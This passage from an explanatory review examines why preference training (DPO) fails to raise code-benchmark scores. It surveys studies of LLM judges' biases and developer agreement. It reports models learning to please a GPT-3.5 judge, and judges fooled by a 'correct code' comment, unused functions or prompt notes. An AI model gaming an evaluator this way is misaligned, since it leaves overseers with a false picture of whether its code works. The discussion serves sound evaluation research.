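The readability labels that Weyssow and colleagues used for training depended heavily on comments. Their scoring guide reserves the top rating for code with comprehensive comments or documentation and gives the lowest to code with few or no helpful comments. GPT-3.5 gave one solution 2 out of 5, explaining that "the code is clear, but the comments are minimal". A model can raise its readability rating by adding comments, which don't affect whether the program passes its tests.

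Changing the judge can make the benefit of preference training disappear. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, DPO raised the score of Weyssow and colleagues' SFT version of Code Llama from 5.83 to 7.08. With GPT-4 as the judge and the same reference answers, the score only rose from 5.84 to 5.85. GPT-3.5 had also rated the answers in the DPO training data, so the model had evidently learned to write what GPT-3.5 rates highly.

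### Do newer judges do better?

Later models have some of the same weaknesses. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, asked judge models whether programs were correct, then edited the programs without changing how they ran. Adding the comment "correct code" reduced the share of faulty Python programs that GPT-4o recognised as faulty from 63.1% to 51.0%. Adding eight unused functions reduced Gemini 2.0 Flash's share from 63.5% to 46.7%. Long random variable names also made Gemini more likely to accept faulty code, and asking it to write test cases first reduced the bias only modestly. Preference labels from such judges could teach a model to pad its programs.

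The instructions to the judge can affect its choice as much as the code does. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) added short notes about the candidate answers to the prompt without changing the answers themselves. A distracting note about presentation lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy at comparing unit tests from 77.5% to 62.5%.

Judges also differ from the developers whose preferences they are meant to represent. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on choices that developers had made while using AI tools. It counted only verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. The best judges agreed with developers 68% of the time on code completion, 67% on chat and 56% on requested edits, where guessing would give 50%. In a sample of 30 examples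 per setting, the majority view of other human annotators matched the developer's choice between 67% and 83% of the time.

In chat, the judges preferred longer explanations, while the developers preferred shorter ones. In code completion, the judges gave too much weight to whether the code worked and too little to its clarity. Judge bias therefore varies by task and doesn't always work against correctness. The strongest judges in these studies date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

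### Which results does a mismatch explain?

A mismatch between preferences and benchmarks is a good explanation for flat code scores after general preference training. Tülu 3's preference data contained little programming, and its developers chose the better answers without running tests. CodeUltraFeedback rewarded explanation and style, so it is not surprising that DPO on its pairs undid part of an earlier gain in correctness. Preferences that don't match the benchmark can still help. When Weyssow and colleagues skipped the extra SFT, DPO on the same pairs raised Code Llama Instruct's HumanEval score.

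A mismatch between preferences and benchmarks explains much less when tests chose the better answer. Magicoder lost more than four points on HumanEval after DPO on test-labelled Code-Optimise pairs. In *IterPref*, plain DPO on test-labelled pairs lowered the scores of both instruction-tuned models. The functional pairs in the pathway study also rewarded passing programs. Faulty tests or easy training problems can make such pairs a poor guide to HumanEval, but both still reward programs that pass tests. A mismatch also can't explain why adding DPO after SFT failed to help on Yin and colleagues' correctness task.

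Held-out preference pairs would help show why an aligned model solves no more benchmark problems than it did before alignment. If it ranks the new pairs better than before, the preferences and the benchmark probably reward different things. If it doesn't, the preference training itself has failed.

A mismatch also doesn't explain by itself why the starting model mattered. If both versions of a model trained on the same pairs, the mismatch was the same for both. A pretrained model might still gain more from such pairs by learning to answer in the expected format, but the SFT step before DPO should already have taught it most of that.
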